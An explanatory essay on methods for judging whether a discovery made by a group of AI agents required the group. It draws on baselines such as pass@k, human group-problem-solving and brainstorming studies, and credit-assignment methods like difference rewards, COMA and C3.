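# How evaluators can tell whether a discovery by a group of AI agents needed the group

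## What it means for a discovery to need a group

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, in which it runs a command or a search, reads the result and picks the next step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can use, its memory, and its rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen. Counted this way, an agent is one run of a model with its own tools and its own context (the text the model has in view), so two agents can be copies of the same model. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that exchange messages while they work, and some of these groups have found mathematical proofs or security flaws. Evaluators need to work out whether one agent would have found the same thing, and whether the same agents would have found it with no contact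 between them.

Suppose a testing team runs a model many times as a single agent to see whether it can break into a certain program, and no run finds a way in. Later a group of agents, all copies of that model, finds a flaw. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller gap between single agents and groups in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents six hours each to exploit a known browser vulnerability and scored them on a scale from 0 to 16. The best of 100 agents working alone reached 6. The best of ten teams of ten, whose members could post notes to a shared forum, reached 7.

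If the flaw needed the group, single-agent tests underestimate the risk, as Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement. Most model cards (developers' reports on their tests of a new model), leaderboards and benchmarks still cover individual models, according to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). Testing every agent separately is not enough either, because agents that each pass their own evaluation can fail once connected, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

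But if the flaw did not need the group, the natural countermeasure of limiting contact between agents, for example by banning message boards, will not lower the risk. An attacker who cannot link a hundred agents can still run a hundred separately and keep whatever the luckiest one finds. A cap on the number of runs or on total computing power might help instead.

### Four comparisons

The claim that a discovery needed the group is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. To test it, an evaluator compares the group with a baseline, a simpler arrangement that the group has to beat, and keeps everything else as equal as possible. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons changed the prompts, tools or computing budget along with the arrangement of the agents, so nobody could tell which change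 had produced the result. Budget here means whatever the agents may use up, whether hours, money, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

An evaluator can change at least four things to test whether a discovery needed a group, and the conclusion can depend on which one they change. Suppose a program has 50 modules, one of which contains a flaw. An agent reads ten modules an hour and always recognises the flaw when it reads the right module. Five agents with one hour each divide the modules among themselves over a shared channel, so they find the flaw every time.

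| Sense of "needed the group" | Comparison in the audit | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with one share of the budget would fail | One agent, one hour | 20% |
| One agent with the whole budget would fail | One agent, five hours | 100% |
| The same agents without contact would fail | Five agents, one hour each, each picking ten modules at random | 67% |
| The group would fail without a particular member | The other four agents, still in contact | 80% |

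The 67% is the chance that at least one of the five separate agents finds the module, since there is a 33% chance that all five miss it. The group did much better than a lone agent with one hour, but no better than a lone agent with five hours, except that it got the answer four hours sooner.

The easiest way for a group to beat the one-share baseline, a single agent with one member's budget, is to use a larger budget in total. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. On a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, a single agent scored 23.8% and the eight-specialist organisation scored 39.0%. When they gave a single agent an equal budget, by making it work until it had written as many tokens as the organisation, it scored 38.8%, so nearly the whole gain came from the extra tokens. The result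 depends on how the budget is measured. They estimated that the equal-token agent took 132 minutes per problem and the organisation 48, so an evaluator who measures the budget in elapsed time could well conclude that the group was necessary.

Another test is to stop the agents from communicating. An ablation removes or disables one part of a system and runs it again to see what is lost. A communication ablation keeps every agent and removes only the messages. This gives the pooled independent baseline, in which the same number of agents work separately and the group succeeds if any one of them does. On a benchmark of hard searches, Zarov and colleagues found that extra tokens raised a single agent's score only from 19.3% to 20.7%, while the organisation scored 28.0% and eight agents without contact scored 35.8%. Having several agents therefore helped on the searches, but they did better without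 being organised. On the proofs, by contrast, the eight separate agents scored 34.8%, below both the organisation and the single agent with extra tokens.

For those last figures, another copy of the model had to pick one of the eight separate answers, and it could pass over a correct proof. Running an exploit shows whether it works, so separate agents will often look better in security work than they do here.

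Wang and colleagues also saw a difference between the effect of adding agents and the effect of letting them communicate in groups of two. On a machine-learning task with a top score of 100, one agent averaged 52.7 points after 12 hours. Teams of two, at six hours per agent, averaged 57.4, and the better of two agents that never communicated averaged 57.6. Adding a second agent helped, but letting the two communicate added nothing at that group size. Whether communication helps can also depend on the model. When the researchers repeated the browser exploit with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents stayed ahead of the teams until both reached the top of the ladder.

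Removing one agent from a group tests how much that agent contributed to the result, but gives little evidence about whether grouping helps in general. *COHORT* (2026) describes a team of agents that devises defences against attacks on emulated company networks. The full team's defences worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% without the critic, the agent that reviews the others' proposals. The critic's leave-one-out credit, the group's score minus its score without that agent, was therefore 8.1 percentage points.

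A credit near zero would not have proved that the critic did nothing, because agents can be redundant. If two agents hold the same password, the group still has it after losing either one, but not after losing both. Some evaluators therefore score many coalitions, which are subsets of the agents working as their own teams. An agent's Shapley value is the average value it adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) defines synergy as information about an outcome that is available only from several agents together. For example, two agents might each hold a random number when only the sum opens a lock.

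### Rates and single events

The comparisons above are all about how often groups of a given kind succeed, or how well they score, over many runs. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) make an unusually clean comparison of this kind. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play small grid games whose rules it had to work out by playing. In one game, LP85, all 64 agents that played alone failed. Teams of five identical agents with a shared workspace solved it in 65% of 20 runs.

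Lone agents won none of their 64 attempts at LP85, but they could still have a small chance of winning. An agent that wins 4.6% of the time would lose 64 times in a row about one time in twenty. Five such agents playing separately would produce at least one win only about 21% of the time, far below the teams' 65%, so contact between the agents mattered on LP85. Of the 25 games, though, LP85 was the most favourable to teams, and on seven games the teams got less far than the same number of separate agents. The comparison also keeps each agent's move allowance fixed, so it doesn't show how one agent with five times as many moves would have done.

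Even when evaluators compare success rates, the result depends on what counts as one try. The *COHORT* team succeeded on 46.7% of attempts, at about five times the cost of a single agent, which succeeded on 10.7%. But each run allowed up to ten attempts in a row, and 98% of the team's runs produced at least one working defence, compared with 78% of the single agent's. The rate per run is more relevant to anybody who needs only one success, as an attacker often does, and the group's advantage on that measure can be much smaller.

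A single event does not give a success rate. Suppose a thousand agents in contact find a flaw once. If a lone agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, at least one of a thousand separate agents would find it about 63% of the time, and the contact may have contributed nothing. If a lone agent's chance is one in ten million, the contact was probably decisive. The success looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence to estimate a lone agent's chance. Two of the most prominent group discoveries of 2026 are single events. One is the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged several of its milestones likely out of reach for a lone agent but hard to assess without further experiments. The other is the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes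 Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a group of about 10,000 agents and no comparison run without contact.

An evaluator who has only one run to study can still ask who contributed what in it. Reruns answer a different question, which is how often the group would succeed without a given agent. In the invented audit, the log would show that one agent read the flawed module and the other four found nothing, so that agent gets all the credit for that run. If the agents divided the modules afresh each time, each would get the flawed module equally often, and the group would find the flaw without any given agent's help 80% of the time. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two questions because when an agent is removed and the system is run again, the remaining agents read different messages and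 may respond differently. The rerun therefore can't show what the original run would have been without that agent's contribution.

### Copies of one model

Many of these groups consist of copies of one model, so one could object that they are really a single agent repeated. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes this objection precise. If the same-model agents in a workflow differ only in their prompts, tools and place in the sequence, one agent playing all the roles in turn will produce the same distribution of transcripts under three conditions. The tools must always do the same thing when given the same input. The choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history and the tools' output. The model must choose its words without randomness, or with randomness that both set-ups share. In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning,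 a single agent performed about as well as such workflows and cost less. Riedl and Rosas similarly argue from information theory that parts can supply only redundant information if they are perfect clones of each other or move in lockstep.

Copies of a model can still differ in context, tools, access and random sampling, and once they do, they count as a group for all of the comparisons above. In the organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained, every agent runs on the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. A data engineer and an analyst differ only in their role descriptions, the material each has read since, and the tools that the CEO agent allows them. Copies can differ in access because one may hold a credential that the others lack, or run on a machine that they cannot reach.

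Random sampling can make agents differ even when nobody designs them to. A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, so two copies with identical instructions can soon produce different text, and each then builds on its own earlier text. Their scores can vary widely. On the machine-learning task that Wang and colleagues used, about 100 separate runs of one model averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. On a formal mathematics task, the average was 3.5 points out of 100, and the best of 100 agents scored 19.0.

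The simulation result assumes either that there are no such differences or that they can all be written into one conversation. That is realistic for a short pipeline in which agents act one after another. It is much less realistic for a hundred agents working at the same time for twelve hours on separate machines, because their combined transcripts would be far longer than one context could hold. In that setting, an evaluator has to run the single agent to find out whether it can make the same discovery.

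The objection about copies doesn't apply to groups that mix different models, but the baseline is harder to define for them because "one agent" could mean any model in the group. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets the stricter standard that the group must beat the best single agent given the same total computing budget.

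## Human groups compared with the same number of people working alone

Psychologists compared groups with individuals decades before there were groups of AI agents, and at first they compared a whole group with one person. In 1932, M. E. Shaw gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class. Two of them, the jealous husbands and the missionaries and cannibals, were about getting people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who could be left together. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Five groups of four students succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, while 21 other students working alone succeeded in 5 of 63. Shaw attributed the groups' higher success rate to the interaction within them.

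Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, pointed out that a group of four should beat one person even if its members never help each other, because it is more likely to include somebody who can solve the puzzle. If each person solves it with probability p, all n people fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is about 65%. A group of ten that solves such a puzzle 65% of the time is six and a half times as successful as a lone person, but its members may have gained nothing from talking.

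Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to each of Shaw's puzzles.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups of four | Predicted for four people without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

On the first and third puzzles the groups did a little better than the formula predicts, but chance alone would produce a larger gap about 40% of the time. On the missionaries puzzle Lorge and Solomon rejected the formula. No value of p explains both the 21 failures by students working alone and the groups' successes well, although the failures don't prove that a lone student had no chance. If each student had a 10% chance, all 21 would fail about one time in nine, and three or more of the five groups would succeed about 23% of the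 time even if contact between members didn't help. The two results together would occur about one time in forty, and no other value of p makes them more likely.

This evidence is weak because the same five groups attempted all three puzzles. Two groups solved all three and two solved none, so the 15 attempts are closer to five independent observations than to 15. No lone student solved more than one puzzle. Lorge and Solomon suggested that groups might have learned more than individuals from one puzzle to the next. That would be a benefit of working together, but Shaw's data aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

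### Pooling the stages of a solution

Lorge and Solomon also tried a second model, in which different people can solve the two stages of a puzzle. In the husbands-and-wives puzzle, the first stage is to realise that the boat should carry just one couple, even though it has room for three people, and the rest is repetitive. The model assumes that 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four then has a 61% chance of including people who can cover both stages, close to the 60% that Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon picked these percentages to fit the result, so the match is not evidence for the model, but it does show that ordinary differences in ability could produce the whole gain.

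They meant the model as an alternative to Shaw's explanation, since nobody in it reasons better by being in a group. But contact still matters, because about 13 of the 61 percentage points come from groups of four in which no member could have solved the puzzle alone. In those groups, somebody who can do only the first stage has to pass the result to somebody who can do only the second. An evaluator who wants to know whether the same agents would have failed without contact should therefore count this pooling as a benefit of the group.

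Lorge and Solomon also proposed a way to measure the percentages. The experimenter takes the people who failed at the first stage, tells them that stage's answer as a fact, and sees who can finish. An evaluator could use the same method on AI agents by giving a lone agent an intermediate result that a group reached and seeing whether it can finish. If it can, the group was useful for reaching that result, and the evaluator can focus on how hard that step is for one agent.

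### pass@k

AI evaluators call the first formula pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts by a model succeeds. If every attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Separate runs of one model fit the formula better than people do, because each run has the same chance of success and no run affects another. The pooled independent baseline for a group of ten copies is the model's pass@10, if each attempt gets the same budget as one member of the group.

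Evaluators should calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds, for each problem and then average the results. Averaging the success rates of different problems first overstates the baseline. For example, a model might solve half the problems in a benchmark 20% of the time and never solve the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, which would suggest a pass@10 of 65%. But ten attempts would solve about 89% of the easier problems and none of the harder ones, so the true figure is 45%. A group that scored 55% would beat this baseline, but the incorrect calculation would make it look worse than separate agents.

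The other mistake is to estimate p from a few attempts and put the estimate straight into the formula. Lorge and Solomon showed that the result is too low on average. For a puzzle that one person in seven solves, tested on 21 people, the baseline for four people comes out about two and a half percentage points too low, which makes the group look better than it should. The evaluator can avoid this bias by counting the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. If a model succeeds in c of N attempts, that share is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is 67% by this method and 65% by the plain formula.

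When no attempt succeeds, as on the missionaries puzzle, both methods give a baseline of zero. But p, the chance that one person succeeds alone, could still be well above zero. After 21 failures it could be about 13%, and if four people each had that chance and worked separately, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The same uncertainty applies to the 64 lone agents that all failed at the game LP85.

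### Brainstorming

Lorge and Solomon tested only whether contact had helped Shaw's groups. They did not expect weaker members to stop a stronger one from solving a puzzle. Research on brainstorming soon showed that contact can do a lot of harm. Alex Osborn, who promoted brainstorming, had claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared twelve groups of four men with 48 men who worked alone. They randomly sorted the 48 into twelve "nominal groups" of four and combined the ideas within each, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked.

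*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, meaning the same number of people working alone. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Evidence on quality was more mixed, partly because researchers measured it in different ways. In an experiment of their own, with four-person groups of German school students, Diehl and Stroebe found that average quality was about the same in both arrangements. The nominal groups had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall. When the students expected to be assessed individually, nominal groups averaged 84 ideas, 13 of them good, and real groups averaged 32 ideas, 3 of them good.

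Diehl and Stroebe tested whether free riding explained the groups' lower output, since people may make less effort when the experimenter will judge only the group's total. Students produced more ideas when told they would be assessed individually, but this explained about 8% of the variation in the number of ideas, compared with 83% for whether people worked together or apart. Diehl and Stroebe also tested fear of criticism. People working alone had fewer ideas when they believed that judges or fellow students would evaluate them. If this fear were already holding groups back, an added threat of evaluation should have affected groups less than individuals. The experiment found no significant difference of that kind, but it had only 64 people and could have missed one.

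Their last experiment tested whether the problem was waiting to speak, which they called production blocking. They put people in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Some had to stay silent until every light was off, and some of those could hear the others through earphones. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany, and everybody had 15 minutes.

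| Arrangement | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Four people talking in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but ignored | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106.0 |

People who had to wait their turn produced about half as many ideas, whether or not they could hear anybody. The gap is large, though each figure is an average of only three sets of four people. Comparing the second and third rows amounts to a communication ablation. Hearing other people's ideas made no significant difference, and the turn-taking rule caused nearly all of the loss.

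It is less clear why waiting hurts idea generation so much. The groups weren't short of time, since people talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe had thought that people might forget their ideas while listening, or drop them as less original, but in that case cutting the sound should have helped, and it didn't. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

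Whether the brainstorming results apply to AI agents depends largely on how the agents communicate. Agents that can post to a shared forum at any time don't have to wait their turn, so the results give little reason to expect them to do worse than the same number of agents working separately. If a group does perform poorly, the results are a reason to check whether its communication rules, which a developer could change, are the cause before concluding that contact between agents doesn't help with the task.

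### Letters and numbers

The best-known counterexample is a code-breaking task. An experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solver tries to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum such as A + B, gets the answer in letters, and then guesses the value of a letter. The experimenter says whether the guess is right.

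*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) compared groups of two to five people with the best of the same number of people working alone. This baseline is demanding because the experimenter picks the best individual after seeing everyone's results. Groups of three, four and five still needed fewer trials than the best individual and proposed more complex equations. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that the study involved 760 students and that pairs didn't tend to beat the better of two individuals.

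Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, ran the same task in another laboratory with 90 students. Thirty worked alone, thirty in pairs and thirty in threes. Each individual or group had up to ten trials, and those who hadn't solved the code by then scored 11. The groups of three averaged 6.7 trials. The best of three individuals averaged 8.5, the second-best 9.9 and the worst 10.6. Pairs averaged 8.87, the same as the better of two individuals. There were only ten groups of three, but the difference between them and the best individuals was statistically significant. The scoring also understated the gap, because somebody who would have needed fifteen trials counted as needing eleven.

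Talking helped here, though it had hurt in brainstorming, partly because other people can often see whether a solver has chosen a good or a bad experiment. Once a solver knows that A + B = F, for example, asking for F − B wastes a trial because the answer must be A. Wiley and Jensen found that 60% of individuals and 53% of pairs wasted a trial in this way at least once, but only 20% of groups of three did. With so few groups, that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Groups of three also chose more informative equations. Using logic and the experimenter's answers, they could have worked out an average of 1.64 letters per trial, compared with 1.18 for the best of three individuals.

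One good suggestion can help the whole group, and the most informative one is to ask for the sum of all ten letters. Because the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, the answer gives the letters for 4 and 5 at once. Anyone in the group can check the arithmetic, and every later trial builds on the result. In brainstorming, one person's idea about unemployment doesn't make the next person's idea any more likely to count, so people gain much less from working together. Knowing the strategy explains only part of the groups' advantage. When experimenters told people which strategy to use, three-person groups still generally needed fewer trials than the best of three individuals.

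Groups can also use a skill that only one member has. Wiley and Jensen gave each student an algebra problem and compared groups by how many members had solved it. Groups of three with one such member did well on the code, while pairs with one did no better than pairs with none. There were only four of those groups of three, so this result is only suggestive. Wiley and Jensen also describe an earlier experiment by Wiley and Jolly on a creative task in which expert knowledge tends to trap people in unpromising ideas. Pairs of one expert and one novice did better than predicted from the success rates of people working alone, while pairs of novices did worse than predicted.

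The letters-to-numbers result also depends on which resource is limited. Three people working alone used about 29 trials between them, more than four times as many as a group of three. If the number of trials matters most, as it would for an attacker who might be caught at each attempt, the group's advantage is much larger than the difference between 8.5 and 6.7. But three people thought about each of the group's trials and talked until they agreed. One person with three times as long to think about each trial might also have stopped repeating equations. Neither experiment tested this, so they show that contact helped but not whether one person with more time could have done as well.

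In a more recent study, *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied the complexity of the task and found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. Even on the complex tasks, groups were only as fast as the fastest individual. A task is more complex if it has more parts and they depend more on each other, according to the Penn Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*. The efficiency result fits the two older lines of research fairly well, since brainstormed ideas hardly depend on each other and the letters in a code depend on each other completely.

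### A general ability of groups

Some researchers think that groups, like people, have a general ability that carries over from one task to another. In 2010 a team led by Anita Woolley gave groups a range of tasks that called for different kinds of collaboration, then analyzed the scores using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in group performance. In tests of individuals, the first factor typically accounts for 30–50%, and psychologists call it general intelligence. Woolley's team called the group factor collective intelligence.

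Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence for a collective intelligence factor and argued that there was not yet enough. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed the largest pool of data so far, which covers 22 studies and 1,356 groups with 5,279 members. They found strong support for a hierarchical model with three components, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley originated the idea and Riedl has since looked for synergy in groups of language models, so both have a stake in it, but the pool is far larger than any single study.

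The collective intelligence factor may not apply to the tasks that matter most for discoveries. *High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. They needed several factors to explain performance on tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between a group's collective intelligence and its performance on other tasks. They also found that most of the studies had not controlled for members' individual intelligence.

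That omission matters because people who have never met could also produce a collective intelligence factor. Suppose each member of some four-person nominal groups solves a typical puzzle 10% of the time, and each member of others solves it 30% of the time. By the pooling formula, the first kind of group succeeds 34% of the time and the second 76%. On harder puzzles, where the individual chances are 5% and 15%, the groups succeed 19% and 48% of the time. The second kind of group does better on both sets, so a factor analysis would find a general ability even though the members never communicated.

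Even if researchers ruled this out, a collective intelligence factor would only rank groups against other groups. The same brainstorming groups could always rank near the top even if every group produced fewer ideas than its members would have produced working separately. To find out whether a discovery needed the group, an evaluator has to compare the group with the same members working separately on the same problem. A high collective intelligence score would also be weak evidence about any one problem, because a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variance in how well groups do on another task.

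## Cooperative games in reinforcement learning: removing an agent or changing its action

The psychologists' experiments measure what contact adds to a whole group, but an evaluator may also want to know what one member added. Researchers who train teams of AI agents need to know this too. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, gets a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before high rewards. A team often shares one reward, so a high reward doesn't show whether one agent's action helped or the others made up for its mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and many of their solutions estimate how the team would have scored if one agent had been missing or had acted differently.

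### Difference rewards

One early solution is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, analysed in 2001. The reward for agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's part replaced by a default)

where z is everything the agents did and G is the team's score. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in its action that raises D_i raises the team's score by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the variation that the other agents cause, which makes it easier for agent i to learn from its reward.

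The default can be that the agent "had never existed", as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* puts it. Wolpert and Tumer called the result the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. An evaluator could also compare the agent with an idle one, or with one that does something typical, and these comparisons can give very different answers.

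Wolpert and Tumer tested several defaults on a game in which players choose which night of the week to go to a bar. The bar is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. In one version, a night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/3) to the team's score, an amount that is highest with three visitors. Suppose 58 of 60 players go on Saturday and the other two go on Monday. Saturday adds almost nothing and Monday adds 1.03. A Monday visitor's credit depends on the default.

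| Default for the Monday visitor | Team's score under the default | Visitor's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0.72 | +0.31 |
| Goes to the bar every night | 4.61 | −3.58 |
| Goes on one night at random | 1.27 (average) | −0.25 |

Going on Monday was better than staying at home but worse than picking a night at random, because five nights were empty. This disagreement about the sign of the credit doesn't matter much for training, because going on Tuesday instead would have raised the visitor's credit by 0.41 under all three defaults, so they favour the same actions. It matters more to an evaluator who reports the credit as the agent's contribution, because the same visit was helpful under one default and harmful under another.

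The default does affect how quickly agents learn, because some defaults cancel more of the noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* compared three defaults over 20 runs with 60 players. An "average" default, which counts the player as partly present every night, did well in every version of the game. Staying at home did slightly worse in versions where each player had to go on several nights. Going every night did badly except where players had to go on six nights. In that version it is nearly the same as the average default, which counts the player as six-sevenths present every night. The average default was the best for training, although no player could actually choose to be partly present.

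In theory, Wolpert and Tumer preferred to compare an agent's action with the average of what it was likely to do, which they called the "aristocrat utility". But that average changes as the agent learns, which changes the reward it is learning from. Researchers are still working on how to choose the default action used for comparison. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) takes it from the agent's own past experience.

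*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible defaults for language models: the agent does nothing, a frozen reference model takes its place, or the experimenter hides its output. If a strong agent finds a flaw that the reference model would also have found, the agent's credit is large under the first default and zero under the second. Both measurements are reasonable, but the first shows whether somebody had to do the job, while the second shows whether it had to be that agent.

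### COMA

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what the team would have scored under the default. That normally takes a simulator that can replay the situation with one agent changed. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called COMA, which replaces the simulator with a learned estimate. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward based on this estimate.

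COMA trains a central critic, a neural network that sees the whole situation and every agent's action and predicts the team's return, meaning its total reward from then on. The critic exists only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on what it can see for itself. To assign credit to one agent, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and asks the critic for the predicted return of each action the agent could have taken. It weights these predictions by how likely the agent was to take each action. The agent's credit is the predicted return of its actual action minus this weighted average:

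A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) · Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by u′)

Here s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, Q is the critic's prediction, and π_i(u′) is the probability that agent i chooses action u′.

Suppose a soldier can fire or retreat. Given what its teammates are doing, the critic predicts a return of 8 if it fires and 4 if it retreats. The soldier currently fires 75% of the time, so the average predicted return is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Subtracting this average gives firing a credit of +1 and retreating a credit of −3, so training makes the soldier more likely to fire.

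Once the soldier has learned to fire 99% of the time, the average is 7.96 and firing gets a credit of only 0.04, even though the team still gains just as much when the soldier fires instead of retreating. The small credit is useful in training, since the agent has little left to learn, but it could badly mislead an evaluator. COMA compares an agent with its own usual behaviour, so an expert that reliably does the right thing gets almost no credit. A difference reward with retreating as the default would give the soldier a credit of 4 for firing, both before and after training.

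Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They limited each agent's view to the firing range of its unit, which made the task much harder. Under a simple hand-written rule, units advanced and then concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time. In battles between teams of five marines, this rule won 98% of the time with a full view and 66% with the limited view.

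They also ran ablations that removed parts of the training method. One gave each agent a critic that used only that agent's observations. Another kept a central critic but replaced each agent's separate average with a single estimate of how good the whole team's position was. The table gives the average percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Units on each side | Hand-written rule | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, shared estimate | COMA |
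|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The central critic helped more than the counterfactual average in three of the four battles. COMA beat the shared estimate by 4 to 10 points in every battle, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all except the one between wraiths. In the mixed battle, COMA's agents did worse than the hand-written rule. These ablations show whether better credit assignment helps a team learn, but every version had the same number of units, so they don't show whether the team needed all its members.

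In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), three other methods did significantly better than COMA, including one in which every agent learned independently from the shared reward. The paper attributes this to the other methods' more efficient use of training games, so COMA may have done worse for reasons unrelated to how it assigns credit. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that COMA did poorly on every task in two StarCraft benchmarks, and mentions that its agents may settle for second-rate actions.

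*SMACv2* (2022), the successor to the StarCraft benchmark, used QMIX and MAPPO as its strong baselines. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into one for the team. MAPPO keeps the central critic but doesn't compute a separate counterfactual for each agent. MAPPO was also among the most consistent methods in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), where COMA was among the weakest. A method can therefore train agents well without explicitly estimating what each agent contributed, and a method's success in training is weak evidence that an evaluator can trust the credit it assigns to each agent.

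### Replacing one message

Foerster and colleagues needed a critic partly because they couldn't rewind StarCraft to an exact earlier moment. An experimenter can rewind a group of language models if the log contains everything they read. *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method that uses this kind of rewinding to run the counterfactual instead of predicting it.

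C3 assigns credit to a message by keeping the transcript before it fixed and having the same model write several alternatives. It then runs the later agents to the end from each message, often several times. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the alternatives. Suppose a planner writes four drafts, each draft is run four times, and the group reaches the right answer in 4, 2, 1 and 1 of those runs. The first draft's success rate is 100% and the average of the other three is 33%, so its credit is 67 percentage points.

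In what Chen and colleagues call a "fixed continuation", the later agents use a frozen version of the model to write new replies to each draft, rather than repeating their old messages. Every draft starts from the same transcript, so the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the earlier work cancel out, which removes a lot of noise. The drawback is that the group can adapt only from the draft onwards. Earlier agents can't plan around the change, and no agent can learn a better way to work with the new message.

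The credit is still noisy because the later agents' replies vary from run to run. If each run has about a 50% chance of success, a credit based on four drafts with four runs each is typically off by about 29 percentage points, according to Chen and colleagues' variance formula. Reducing the error to 10 points would take about 33 runs per draft, or more than 130 runs to assess one message.

In a test by Chen and colleagues, a few real runs ranked a two-agent team's alternative messages much more accurately than a critic's predictions did. The reference ranking came from running each message 16 times. C3, which used four real runs per message, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with that ranking, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same kind of data. A second set of 16 runs per message had a correlation of only 0.73 with the first, so C3 was close to the best score possible. This is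 a reason to be wary of using a critic like COMA's to judge each agent's contribution in a group of language models.

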